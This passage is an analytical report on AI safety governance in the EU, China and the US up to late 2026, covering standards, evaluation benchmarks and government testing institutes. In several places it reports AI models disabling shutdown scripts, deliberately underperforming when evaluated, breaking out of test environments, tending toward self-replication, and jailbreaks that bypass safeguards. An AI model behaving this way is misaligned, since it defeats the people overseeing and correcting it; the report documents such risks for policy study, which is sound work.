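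The Commission's check is substantive. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. They use a checklist to assess whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. The Commission also rejected using the existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut, because that standard's concept of risk differs too much from the Act's.

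### Human oversight in three documents

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which was human agency and oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act made oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains. JTC 21 first covered oversight in the same draft standard as logging and transparency. In March 2026 it moved transparency and oversight into a separate project, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and by August that project's draft covered only oversight. The list of clauses in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the framework draft, shows how far the engineers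 have developed each idea.

| 2019 guidelines | Article 14 of the Act | 2026 draft standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to abort an operation safely | A stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state | A clause on moving to a safe state | Testable |
| A person can override a decision | A person can disregard, override or reverse an output | A clause for each of these three functions | Testable |
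| Safeguards against relying on AI too much | Overseers are aware of automation bias | Clauses on awareness and on testing for this bias | Partly testable |
| Oversight suited to the system | Measures in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Selecting and documenting measures, with a reaction time | Process |
| People decide whether to use AI at all, considering its wider social and economic effects | A person can decide not to use the system in a particular situation | No clause on wider effects | Mostly gone |

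An inspector can check the first two by operating the controls while the system is running. Automation bias is harder to check. A tester could give recruiters some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many they accept, but someone would still have to decide how many is too many.

The draft also has a clause for cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, and it treats reviewing decisions afterwards as one category of oversight. That is realistic for very fast systems, but a later review can only correct harm that has already happened, which is less than most people would expect from "human oversight".

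This standard probably had to drop the wider question of whether to use AI at all, because a software company cannot decide for a hospital whether AI should sort its patients. The Act addresses part of that question elsewhere, by requiring public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

Risk management has become almost entirely a process requirement. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, reduce the risks, test the result and keep records. Providers must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two recruitment companies could set different limits on how often their software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, and both could comply. An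 auditor could easily confirm that the limits exist but would find it much harder to judge whether they are good enough. This seems to leave some of the discretion that the Commission's checklist is meant to remove.

The requirements for logging are more concrete. A draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* would require a system to record events automatically throughout its life. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to make sure the logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. Engineers can test whether a system meets these requirements, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might find the logs more useful than any policy on acceptable risk.

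### Missed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the national bodies would skip the formal vote on any draft that did well in the enquiry.

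Both changes weakened checks that are supposed to produce consensus. The working groups, which normally write the text themselves, would receive the six drafts "for information and final comments". Without a formal vote, public comments would have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a company could gain the presumption of conformity from a text with known faults. Small groups also favour organisations that can afford to keep an expert on the work full time. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that every draft would still go to the working groups, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

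The first draft to reach the enquiry in this period covered quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. It failed because too few countries supported it and those countries made up too small a share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London that March to settle the disputed points. The standard, EN 18286, was finished by October, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This is an example of the second attempt that Bowen added to Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, and it succeeded nine months after the enquiry closed.

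It is the only cited standard so far. The others are at various stages:

| Standard | Public enquiry | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Began October 2025, seven weeks late | Published and cited |
| Cybersecurity | Began May 2026, eight months late | Draft |
| Logging | Began May 2026, 15 months late | Draft, with publication planned for the end of May 2027 |
| Risk management | Began May 2026 | Draft; German comment period ended in November 2026 |
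| Human oversight | German comment period ended in October 2026 | Draft |

JTC 21 has produced many other documents. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards and 35 in development. One of the published standards sets out what a professional AI ethicist should know. But very few of these texts were meant to give companies a presumption of conformity, so the total is a poor measure of progress on the high-risk duties.

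In 2025 Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel published *European AI Standards*, a study based on interviews with 23 organisations affected by the Act. Interviewees thought a company would need about a year to comply with a single technical standard, but under the timetable at the time it would have had six to eight months. Some expected to spend around €100,000 a year on compliance staff, a large sum for a start-up. Smaller companies said they could not spare people to sit on standards committees.

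These figures are rough because the sample is small, companies have an interest in making regulation sound expensive, and they were estimating the cost of unfinished standards. The point about time is more convincing, because a company cannot design a product around a text that is still changing. The new timetable also leaves companies little time. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027, they will have about six months before the first postponed duties begin, even if the Commission cites it immediately.

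### Regulation 2026/1744

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Their start would depend on when the standards and other guidance were ready, with a final date as a backstop. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also remove an incentive to stall, because under the Commission's version a company could have delayed its own obligations if its experts slowed down the drafting of the standards.

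The result was Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
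| National test environments for new AI products | Due August 2026 | Due August 2027 |
| Prohibited practices | Eight | Ten, with the new bans applying from December 2026 |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Narrow legal basis | Wider legal basis |
| The Commission's AI Office | Mainly general-purpose models | A larger enforcement role |

The core high-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight, remain in the amended AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that requirements are easier for some categories of business. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change on bias as an extension of the legal basis under data protection law. This change could help or harm the people concerned, because a company can hardly find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without data on ethnicity, but collecting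 that data creates a privacy risk.

The most important weakening comes from the postponement, which lets more systems qualify for an existing exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, points out that this exemption now depends on the later dates. Under the original timetable, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. It can now stay exempt for as long as its maker avoids a significant design change. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for private users, so the postponement will leave some products permanently exempt. Because most AI software changes often, the number will depend on how regulators interpret "significant".

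Supporters of the delay have a fairly strong practical case. The duties would have started with no cited standard, and many member states had not finished setting up the authorities that would enforce them. Small companies would have had to guess what the Act required, while large ones could have paid lawyers to interpret it.

More than a hundred civil society groups had condemned the wider package in November 2025 as a retreat from digital rights. The delay leaves rejected job applicants without the promised safeguards for another 16 months. By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time.

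Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Writing specifications would also have taken time, and the Commission wanted to keep the consensus among industry and other groups that a standard represents. The missing standards therefore made a delay reasonable but not unavoidable. The wider exemption for existing products is harder to defend, because legislators could have postponed the duties and still applied them, from December 2027, to everything launched after August 2026.

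As of December 2026, the EU has therefore postponed its commitment to binding duties for high-risk systems, and the exemption slightly weakens it. The chain of approvals explains much of this. European companies jointly requested a pause in July 2025, after the first deadline had passed, so their request cannot have caused the original delay, though it may have made politicians more willing to postpone the duties. Companies could also have influenced the timetable from inside the committee, which is one reason its membership matters.

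### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, published a study of JTC 21's membership in January 2025. It found that 55% of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 23 (16%) came from universities and 13 (9%) from civil society (*Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*).

The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, citing a survey the committee carried out in spring 2025. Both this and the campaigners' figures could be true, because the categories differ. A self-employed consultant might count as "independent" in the survey but as a business interest in the campaigners' figures.

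Of the 195 eligible people, 146 replied to the survey, and more than half of those (at least 74) came from outside industry. The outside share of the whole committee could be as low as 38% if everyone who did not reply worked for industry, and would be at least 63% if none of them did. ETUC, the trade union confederation whose newsletter reported the survey, accepts that the replies may not be representative.

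Neither count measures influence. An expert whose employer pays for every meeting can shape a text more than several volunteers who attend occasionally. But a representative of Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. Consumer and trade union bodies also take part, with EU funding. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the trade union body ETUC about €366,000.

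The Commission defends a large role for industry by arguing that standards need technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but a much weaker one against publishing who employs them.

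The text gives little support to the strongest version of the complaint. The sentence that lets providers decide which risks are acceptable closely follows one in ISO 14971, the long-established standard for managing the risks of medical devices, from which the draft also takes some definitions. The engineers may have copied a method they knew, even though the result looks like something an industry lobby might have written. The method may suit fundamental rights less well than medical devices, because a hospital can count injuries from a faulty pump more easily than an employer can count unfair rejections.

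Outsiders could judge all this better if they could see the committee's records. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, only participants can see working documents, and the code of conduct bars experts from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. In their reply to the Ombudsman, the standards bodies pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft, and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Reading the drafts can also cost money; DIN sells the one on risk management from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

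The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission argues that this applies only once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, because a draft has no legal effect. It also argues that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not ruled either way on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

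On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to act. In October the Commission had already proposed reforms to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Speed and broader representation may conflict, since the quickest way to finish a draft is to leave it to a few experts whose employers can spare them.

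## Chinese AI safety standards and tests

China's 2017 plan promised safety standards and a platform for testing AI products. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes most of the standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the best-known tests. TC260 has worked much faster than its European counterpart, and by early 2024 it had a detailed test for chatbots. That test mostly checks whether a chatbot says something forbidden. Since 2024, TC260 has also described more extreme risks, such as AI escaping human control, but it has mainly produced plans for these.

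### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. Each version is a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

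| Version | Loss of control | Misuse | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Weapons and cyberattacks | Few that target these risks |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | More on weapons knowledge; criminals adapting open models | Removing weapons data from training; emergency "circuit breakers" |
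| 3.0 (2026) | Current models that disobey, deceive testers or break out of test environments | Cyberattacks by people without technical skill | A risk management framework for AI agents |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the technical measures in the first version largely ignored the most extreme risks it identified. The second version was more practical. It proposed excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They were less impressed by its response to misuse of open models, which anyone can download and alter. TC260 said only that developers should assess more carefully how flaws spread from these models.

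Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what it does and how widely people use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Regulators in each industry are supposed to adapt this scale.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, changed the framework's approach to loss of control most. Earlier versions treated it as a future possibility, but this one lists similar behaviour among the flaws of existing models. A text box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models, but the last case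 resembles the July intrusion by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions.

The preface adds that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to control it. But the section on principles still makes promoting innovation the "first priority". The chapter that covers disobedient models also lists foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk, which uses *anquan* in its widest sense.

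Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The framework's practical importance therefore depends on the standards and rules that follow.

### Which risks have a standard

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan, the AI Safety Standards System, which listed 24 existing and future standards to implement the first framework. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the standards on misuse for cyberattacks were approved or in progress, while those on loss of control, agents and model alignment were only planned. One entry was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

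On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group dedicated to AI safety, which it had previously handled in a group that also dealt with quantum computing. The new group is chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. One vice-chair came from CAICT and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for anticipating the risks of frontier models. TC260's six priorities for the year, reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, were mostly closer to current products. They included AI companions, agents, guardrails, personal data and the grading of applications by risk. By April TC260 had still not updated the 2025 plan to match the second framework.

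On 12 and 13 May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's second full meeting and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Each proposal still has to go through drafting, public comment and approval before it becomes a standard.

Work on agents is probably the most likely route to a first standard on loss of control. In a 90-page report, TC260 identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China found that the report mostly concerned everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also covered limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would matter if an agent ignored its instructions for any reason. That May, the Cyberspace Administration and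 other agencies also issued agent guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

The table shows the furthest stage that the published record supports for each risk.

| Risk named in the frameworks | Standard |
|---|---|
| Illegal content and discrimination | In force |
| Unlabelled AI-generated content | In force |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Some approved and others in progress by January 2025 |
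| Unsafe agents | Security framework in drafting, others proposed |
| Loss of control | Guardrails guide planned, no dedicated standard identified |
| Help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | No dedicated standard identified |

TC260 can work quickly. Some of the labelling standards were in force within nine months of the January 2025 plan. Content standards may have come first because content is the Cyberspace Administration's main concern. They are also easier to write, because a committee can define a forbidden answer and count how often a model gives it, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control.

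As of December 2026, the commitment to safety standards and testing is operationalized, because TC260 has published standards that companies have to take seriously. This assessment is based almost entirely on the standards for content and labelling.

### How a chatbot passes

TC260 issued its basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators use it to decide whether a chatbot may launch. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine.

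A company has to pass several checks, either by itself or through an outside assessor:

1. **Training data.** Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
2. **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
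3. **Questions to refuse.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should not answer and draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. **Questions to answer.** The company writes another 500 or more that the model should answer and again draws at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last check stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so the chatbot has to say something about these subjects that the assessor finds acceptable.

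The pass mark for answers is an average, which can hide complete failure on one kind of harm. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, on socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 20 is 1%, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point and could still pass. Failing every question on one of the 17 risks would lower the score by about 2.5 points, but a company is more likely to notice that failure because the third check tests those risks again.

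In the same 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy or modify itself, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It provided no question bank, sample size or pass mark for any of these risks. A company could therefore meet every numerical requirement without testing whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

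A bank of questions would also be a poor test of some of these risks, because a model's answers do not show what it would do with access to a computer. Researchers have started to develop better tests. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, put 21 models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a sudden rise in server load. More than half showed a tendency towards what the researchers called uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou's working group could adapt such experiments for a standard, but it would still have to decide what result counts as a pass.

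### What CAICT has tested

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. Companies register their models for each round of tests, and CAICT usually publishes the results without saying which model got which score. The first version covered harmful content and resistance to attack, and even had categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese.

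The benchmark results CAICT published in 2025 covered much less. The first-quarter results covered only hallucination, and all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but later withdrew this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) because he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write computer code. Concordia AI still considers the 2025 results narrower than the 2024 framework. This seems right, since neither hallucination nor writing code has much to do with a model seeking power.

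The coding tests were nonetheless a serious attempt to measure misuse. CAICT tested 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more sophisticated prompts to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It did not name the two high-risk models, so organisations choosing between the 15 could not use the results to avoid them.

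CAICT published the full results in November 2025 with a report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. CAICT gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm unlikely in the near term, though very severe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* quotes CAICT as saying that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws and values.

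On 10 February 2026, less than three months later, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark with a new section on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Other new sections cover agents and particular industries, such as energy and finance. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

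CAICT scheduled its next round of tests for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests Ding highlighted from the announcement covered coding models, smartphones, development platforms and security tools. Concordia AI found that the categories for the first half of the year included only part of the new benchmark, and in April it could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. The frontier section therefore shows what CAICT thinks it should measure, which is some progress, but it is not evidence that Chinese models are safe in these respects.

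Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The Straits Times reports that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### From experts to leaders, and back

Many observers of Chinese AI policy think that concern about frontier risks began among experts and gradually reached the leadership. The timing partly supports this. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published four months before the first framework, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety, including work on power-seeking. An internationally connected group of experts then created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment says was designed to fit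 China's domestic politics. But leaders had been talking about human control for years, so whether experts or leaders raised these concerns first depends on which terms one traces.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Expert committee under the science ministry | AI always under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI always under human control |
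| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI could copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | AI always controlled by humanity |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | AI always under human control |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI always under human control; models that resist shutdown |
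| November 2026 | The Party journal *Qiushi* | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival |

Xi's 2026 speech is fairly weak evidence that TC260's warnings had reached him, because the general phrase about human control that he repeated had been official for years. His own initiative used it a year before the first framework. It may still have come from experts, since the science ministry's committee used it in 2021. Li also made his remark, which Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports, two months before TC260 adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle.

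The more specific scenario is better evidence of upward movement. TC260 described AI that copies itself and seeks power in 2024, and added a sudden leap in intelligence in 2025. More than a year later, the *Qiushi* article similarly argued that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion, and it does not call for slowing AI down.

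Wording also passes from leaders' speeches into safety frameworks. The third framework repeats the list of measures, from laws to emergency response, that Xi had given in Shanghai two months earlier. Its preface refers to four "questions of the times" about AI, probably the four that open Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a state-media article about the speech. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies among the drafters, a cyberspace research academy and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there would be expected to include the leader's latest words.

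Experts and leaders may also have responded separately to the same events. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the change largely to the technology itself, and partly to groups in China that raised the subject and got some attention from leaders. The speaker thinks the leadership had begun to consider AI safety but had not decided what to think about it. Leaders may also be worried about a different danger from Chinese developers losing control of their own AI. The day before TC260 released the third framework, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned that American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

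Expert warnings that did not reach leaders are also easier to overlook than those that did. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert committee published a report on threats to human survival and proposed emergency procedures for halting the release of dangerous models. The official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. The government's white paper on arms control, published the same month, discussed the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have singled out chemicals because China had just helped host a workshop on them.

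The detailed warnings probably began with experts, and standards bodies gave them an official form before the Party's main journal took them up. There is less evidence that top leaders share the experts' view of the danger. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark five months before Xi spoke in Shanghai, so changes in testing have not simply followed his speeches.

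## Government AI safety institutes and their changed mandates

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Both institutes have continued to test models, though some observers took the renaming to mean that the governments were giving up the work. The American institute now has agreements with more developers, but both institutes cover a narrower range of harms than before, and the newest US tests are largely secret. China's counterpart still has "safety" in its name but does not test models.

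### The American institute becomes CAISI

The US institute grew out of Biden's Executive Order 14110 and was part of NIST. It was to develop tests and guidelines that would speed up safe innovation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

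Later that year the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests mainly measured whether the models could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American institute was therefore already concentrating on national security risks before it was renamed, and its tests later changed less than its language did.

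In February 2025 the Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Axios reported that the institute was a target, but could not tell whether officials objected to its work or found new staff the easiest to fire. The institute narrowly escaped large cuts. That May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, an early draft of the renaming announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities and kept "safety" in its name.

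The final announcement, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), came out on 3 June and created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security, yet CAISI's mandate was mostly about national security. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which could be awkward because its own test results might support such regulation.

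| | AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Tests and guidelines for safe AI | Tests for security risks, comparisons with foreign AI, opposition to foreign rules |
| Staff | Mostly on probation in early 2025 | No published headcount found; officials say recruitment is hard |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million in 2026; White House asked for $28 million in 2027 |
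| Agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Published tests | American models, before release | Mostly Chinese models, after release |

The budget does not suggest that the government abandoned testing. CAISI received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (NIST's own slides put the 2026 figure at $11 million.) *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the White House proposed raising this to $28 million for 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratories as a whole by about 14%. It describes the increase as a way to promote American AI abroad as well as to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so not all of the money would pay for safety work.

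Even $28 million is not much for CAISI's work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in private companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has a bill that would establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs about $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. CAISI now rests mainly on executive decisions, so a statute would matter more than the extra money if a future president wanted to close it.

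### More tests than publications

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its restrictions. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. CAISI had changed directors shortly before the announcement. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days and replaced by Chris Fall.

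Only a few of the evaluations are public. At least five have been published, all of Chinese models: two of DeepSeek's models, two of Moonshot's Kimi series and one of GLM-5.2. The emphasis on China was deliberate. Slides from NIST (2026) list testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points among its duties under the Action Plan. The US government therefore now checks chatbots for political content, as China's does, but to expose the party line rather than enforce it.

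The most detailed recent example is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026. The testers told Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of a target, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

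The testers warned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly protected systems. The result is still useful to a company deciding whether to worry about the model, which anyone would soon be able to download. It is much less useful to a company choosing between the American models in the comparison, because the text does not name them.

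The assessment also provides some evidence about CAISI's independence. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the unit, and a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd, a Republican, asked them to let it continue, arguing that open results help researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. CAISI published the assessment six weeks after the newspaper's report, so any ban was partial or brief. However, one joint report on a Chinese model does not show whether CAISI can freely publish results on American models.

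### The June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June gave the leading role in a new testing scheme to other agencies. Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the scheme should work roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
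2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive it.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

NIST is consulted on the scheme's design, but the order does not list it among the bodies that the NSA must consult about which models are covered. Giving that decision to the NSA, a more powerful agency, partly closes the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society described, but only for cyberattacks. The order sets no similar benchmark for biological or chemical weapons, which remain with CAISI, or for models that escape their operators' control.

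The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if important developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which predate Trump's second term, did not provide for public reporting of test results either.

US officials finished the details of voluntary AI safety tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official would not immediately say what the tests measured or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House had still not published the testing framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains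 hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

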